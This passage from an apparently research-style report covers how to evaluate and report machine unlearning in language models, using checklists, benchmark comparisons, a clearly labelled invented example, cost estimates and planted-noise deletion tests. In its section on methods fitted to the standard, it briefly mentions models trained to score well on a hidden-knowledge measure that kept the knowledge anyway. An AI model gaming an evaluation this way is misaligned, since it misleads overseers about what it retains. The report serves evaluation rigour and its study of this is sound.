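| Data splits | Forget set, retain training data, tuning questions and final questions, with any overlap | The model looks intact because it trained on the test answers | Thaker and colleagues; reporting overlap is synthesis |
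| Formats | A score for each question format, including one hidden from the developers | The method recognises the format instead of the subject | Thaker and colleagues; Feng and colleagues |
| Neighbours | Scores on closely related facts and on prompts that mix forgotten and retained material | A broad average hides local damage | Mixed prompts from Thaker and colleagues; related facts are synthesis |
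| Attacker | The four aspects above | Readers compare a weak test with a strong one | Thaker and colleagues |
| Recovery test | Information added, all training settings, and the same test on the retrained model | The test teaches the answers | Feng and colleagues; the retrained control is synthesis |
| Tuning | Trials, ranges and selection rule for every method | A badly tuned rival loses | *Learning What to Forget* |
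| Seeds | Number of original models and of unlearning runs, with the variation | One lucky model decides the result | Lanyon and colleagues |
| Judge | Model version, instructions, and agreement with people | A change of judge looks like a better method | *LLJ Cards*; the exact list is synthesis |
| Components | Every score before any aggregate | A high score in one area hides a collapse in another | Xu and colleagues |
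| Curve | Utility at each level of forgetting | The choice of checkpoint decides the ranking | *Forget What Comes Next* |
| Verdict | Thresholds set in advance, and a list of tests not run | The team picks a threshold that its result happens to meet | Xu and colleagues |

*Learning What to Forget* shows why several of these items matter. Its main score subtracts the percentage loss on retained questions from the percentage reduction on forgotten ones. On TOFU with Llama-3.1-8B, JensUn scored 88.3 and RMU 85.9. But when another language model judged their answers to general requests against the original model's, RMU's win rate was 50.5% and JensUn's was 11%. JensUn's model had become very repetitive, which the main score didn't reflect.

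RMU's good result also depended on tuning. Earlier work had ranked it below several preference-based methods on TOFU. *Learning What to Forget* tuned most methods with 50 trials on a small model and five more learning rates on the larger one, and RMU then beat all the preference-based methods.

Rankings can also change with the size of the forget set. In the same paper's results for Llama-3.2-1B, DPO scored best when the model had to forget two authors but second worst when it had to forget twenty. The team had tuned the methods on the largest set and ran each final experiment only once. A report that included only one of the sizes could have presented DPO as either a clear winner or a failure.

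A report can include a very strict version of the neighbour item by adding a bioS test, as *Forget What Comes Next* does. The model learns the occupations and university majors of invented people, then has to forget only the occupations. RMU reduced accuracy on occupations almost to chance, but also reduced accuracy on the same people's majors from 99% to 19%. The paper's own method, PINT, kept accuracy on majors at 97%. PINT trains the model so that its internal representation of a text reveals as little as possible about the next token.

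A team that can run only one seed can still say so clearly. *Graph-Guided Selective Unlearning for Language Models* (2026) states that its runs used one training seed. It gives confidence intervals for some of its questions but doesn't present them as variation between seeds.

A judge's mistakes can add up when one accepted answer among several rewordings is enough to count a fact as known. Suppose that a judge wrongly accepts 2% of incorrect answers and that the model answers ten versions of each question. If the mistakes are independent, a model that gets every answer wrong will still be credited with 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%, of the facts. The judge in *Learning What to Forget* agreed with people on about 96% of 440 answers, but its errors could still matter under such a rule. Scoring the retrained model with the same judge and rule would show how much of the apparent leakage comes from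 these errors and from lucky guesses.

### Reporting the full curve

The curves in *Forget What Comes Next* are Pareto frontiers, which cover seven methods and about 2,400 settings. To summarise a curve, the paper first rescales a run's forgetting score m, where lower means more forgetting:

$$f=\min\left(\frac{m_{\text{orig}}-m}{m_{\text{orig}}-m_{\text{target}}},\,1\right)$$

The target is the retrained model's score or, on WMDP, the level of guessing. Utility u is a fraction of the original model's, also capped at 1. The summary is the area under the curve:

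$$A=\int_0^1 \max_{i:\,f_i\ge f} u_i\,df$$

The maximum is over all runs i with forgetting of at least f. Suppose one method has three runs, which keep 98% of utility at f = 0.5, 95% at f = 0.8 and 80% at f = 1. Its area is 0.5 × 0.98 + 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.80 = 0.935. A second method has a single run, which keeps 93% of utility at f = 1, so its area is 0.93. The first method has the slightly larger area, but the second is far better for anyone who needs to match the retrained model. PINT's average area was 0.95, against at most 0.90 for the other methods, but a developer should look at the part of the curve that matters for the intended use.

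Because of the caps, the area does not reflect over-unlearning or utility above the original model's. NPO and UNDIAL exceeded the original model's utility on TOFU by training on questions that were also in the utility test. The curves show the uncapped scores, so they are more informative than the areas.

A curve also favours lucky runs, because it keeps only the best one at each level. All the runs on a given benchmark used the same seed, so the paper's results don't show how much the curves would move with a different seed. Repeating just the settings on the curve with new seeds, and scoring them on new questions, would check this with few extra runs.

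### What each kind of claim adds

A deletion claim needs the most evidence, starting with the membership tests that Thaker and colleagues recommend. If attackers may have the earlier model, the tests should use it too. Evaluators should also test the model on new problems of the same kind as the deleted data, to address Yoon and colleagues' concern about skills learned from that data. They should check search indexes, caches and saved conversations for the stored copies that Xu and colleagues discuss. We add, as our own synthesis, that the report should compare the unlearned model with several retrained ones, so that ordinary variation between retrained models isn't mistaken for a trace of the deleted data.

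For copyright, the report should score wording and facts separately. This recommendation is also a synthesis of the sources. A publisher may own an article's sentences but not the events in it, and the two can differ greatly in how hard they are to remove. On MUSE's news articles, PINT matched the retrained model on word-for-word reproduction and kept 91% of its utility. But no method in *Forget What Comes Next* matched the retrained model on questions about the articles' facts without losing at least a third of its utility. Feng and colleagues' memorization tests are well suited to copyright claims. The score should also use the worst of many sampled answers.

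A report that claims to have removed a dangerous capability should include results for written answers as well as multiple-choice questions. The unlearned model doesn't have to match a retrained one. If the weights are public, the report should also include results after fine-tuning and after quantization, since anyone can do both. A system that can search the web should be tested with search turned on. The developer should publish which neighbouring questions the model is still allowed to answer, so that readers can tell intended losses from damage. Except for the comparison of answer formats, these recommendations are this report's own synthesis.

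### An invented example

Suppose a team develops a method called X and tests it on TOFU with Llama-3.2-1B. All the details and results below are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Goal | Suppress facts about 20 of the 200 authors; as a separate claim, delete the influence of their 400 questions |
| Reference | Five models trained without the 20 authors |
| Data splits | Of 3,600 retained questions, 3,000 for unlearning, 300 for tuning and 300 for the final test, with no overlap |
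| Formats | Direct questions for tuning; rewordings by a second team for the final test |
| Neighbours | Prompts that pair a forgotten author with a retained one |
| Attacker | Plain-English questions, text replies only, up to 64 tries, no earlier model; access to weights for the deletion claim only |
| Recovery test | One pass over questions about the other 180 authors, for X and the retrained models |
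| Tuning | 27 settings each for X and SimNPO, chosen on the tuning questions and the forget set |
| Seeds | Five original models, with one unlearning run on each |
| Judge | One fixed model version, which agreed with people on 385 of 400 answers |
| Curve | 99% of utility halfway to the retrained model's forgetting score, 97% on reaching it |
| Thresholds | At most 5 points more forgotten facts than the retrained models, and at most 5 points fewer retained ones |
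| Not tested | Membership inference, quantization, repeated deletion requests |

The results are averages over five models of each kind, with standard deviations in brackets where the argument needs them.

| Test | Original | Retrained | X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten authors, one answer | 93% | 12% (1) | 14% (2) |
| Forgotten authors, best of 64 answers | 99% | 55% (2) | 71% (3) |
| Retained authors, asked alone | 88% | 88% (1) | 85% (1) |
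| Retained authors, paired with a forgotten one | 86% | 86% (1) | 62% (3) |
| MMLU | 45% | 45% | 45% |
| Extraction strength on forgotten authors | 0.71 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Extraction strength after the recovery test | – | 0.06 | 0.21 |

With one answer per question, X scores 2 points higher than the retrained models (95% confidence interval about −0.5 to 4.5). The whole interval is below the 5-point limit. This is better evidence than a high p-value on TOFU's own test, because the interval limits how large the difference could be.

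But the suppression claim allowed 64 tries, and with that many, X scores 16 points higher than the retrained models, so the claim fails. The team may report that X works against someone who asks only once, provided it says that it chose this narrower claim after seeing the scores. A new set of questions could then confirm the narrower claim.

The team can say that X preserves knowledge of the other authors when users ask about them separately. The results don't support a broader claim, because accuracy on paired prompts is 24 points below the retrained models'. The unchanged MMLU score doesn't support one either, since MMLU has no questions about these authors.

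The deletion claim also fails, because training on the other 180 authors tripled X's extraction strength but did not change that of the retrained models. X's weights must therefore still have held some of the information. It is unknown whether an attacker could identify individual training questions.

A paper that reported only one answer per question and MMLU could have announced near-perfect unlearning at no cost.

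### Cost

Much of the core takes almost no extra work, because a team already knows its goal, data, settings and component scores and only has to write them down. Extra runs on TOFU are also quick. In *Forget What Comes Next*, making a one-billion-parameter model forget 20 authors took 20 to 90 seconds on one GPU, and the standard tests took three to five minutes. If each original or retrained model takes about ten minutes to train, as in the seed study by Lanyon and colleagues, the models and tuning runs in the invented example would take roughly six hours.

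The full curves take much more compute. The 2,400 settings took about 2,000 hours on H100 GPUs, or 50 minutes each. A smaller team could run nine settings per method, as the same paper did for one benchmark, and publish all the results so that others can add to them.

Judging fees are another expense. *Learning What to Forget* reports a cost of $180 per final evaluation. At that rate, judging X's five models would cost at most $900, and judging all 27 tuning runs would add at most another $4,860.

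Tuning on a score that doesn't need a judge avoids most of that expense but can mislead. In one comparison, *Learning What to Forget* used the difference in extraction strength between retained and forgotten questions. FUNDIAL scored 0.712 and the paper's own method 0.717, but their judge-based scores were 35.4 and 78.1. A team that tunes this way should therefore also judge a few of the settings it rejected, to check that it hasn't discarded the best ones.

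### Large models without a retrained version

If a model is too large to retrain, a team can test the method on a smaller one, but the result may not transfer. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) found, at several learning rates, that the effect of unlearning depended on a model's earlier training path. Across four random seeds, the results for each path were close at first but spread out as unlearning continued. The report should therefore describe how the original model was trained and present the small-model result as evidence about the method, not about the large model.

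Planted noise provides a direct test without retraining. During pretraining, a developer adds a random vector ξ to the numerical input for some sequences and keeps a record of it. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the same input without the noise, and ε the size of the noise. The test computes:

$$I=-\frac{\langle g,\xi\rangle}{\varepsilon\lVert g\rVert}$$

I follows a standard normal distribution if the model was not trained on the noise, and tends to be positive if it was. *Forget What Comes Next* averages I over 48 planted sequences and rescales the result so that 0 means undetectable. With so few sequences, a model that was not trained on the noise would usually score within about 0.16 of zero. PINT made the noise undetectable and kept 91% of the model's utility, while the best of the other methods kept 63%.

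The developer has to plant the noise before knowing what anyone will want deleted, and the test covers only the sequences where the noise was planted. A method could also remove the trace of the noise without removing the facts in the text from the model. The test is therefore a useful check on a deletion method, but it doesn't prove that a particular request succeeded. Without a retrained model or a planted trace, a team can still measure suppression but has little basis for claiming deletion.

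### Methods fitted to the standard

Developers can optimise for any published standard. Models trained to score well on a measure of hidden knowledge have improved their scores while keeping the knowledge, and the same could happen with a familiar set of rewordings or a standard relearning test. If a reporting form doesn't specify the tests, developers could also easily fill it in with ones they know their method passes.

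The best protection is to let another team choose some of the final questions and attack settings after the developers have stopped changing the method. The attacks should stay within the stated attacker assumptions. If the claim is only that a chatbot suppresses certain information, testers shouldn't reject it because they recovered the information by fine-tuning weights that users will never have. The report should also distinguish tests that are "not relevant to this claim" from those that were "not tested". Otherwise, a team could use the first label to excuse skipping a test it expected to fail.

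Hidden questions lose their value if developers can repeatedly submit new versions and see their scores. The testers would have to limit submissions or replace the questions regularly, and report how many attempts each team made.
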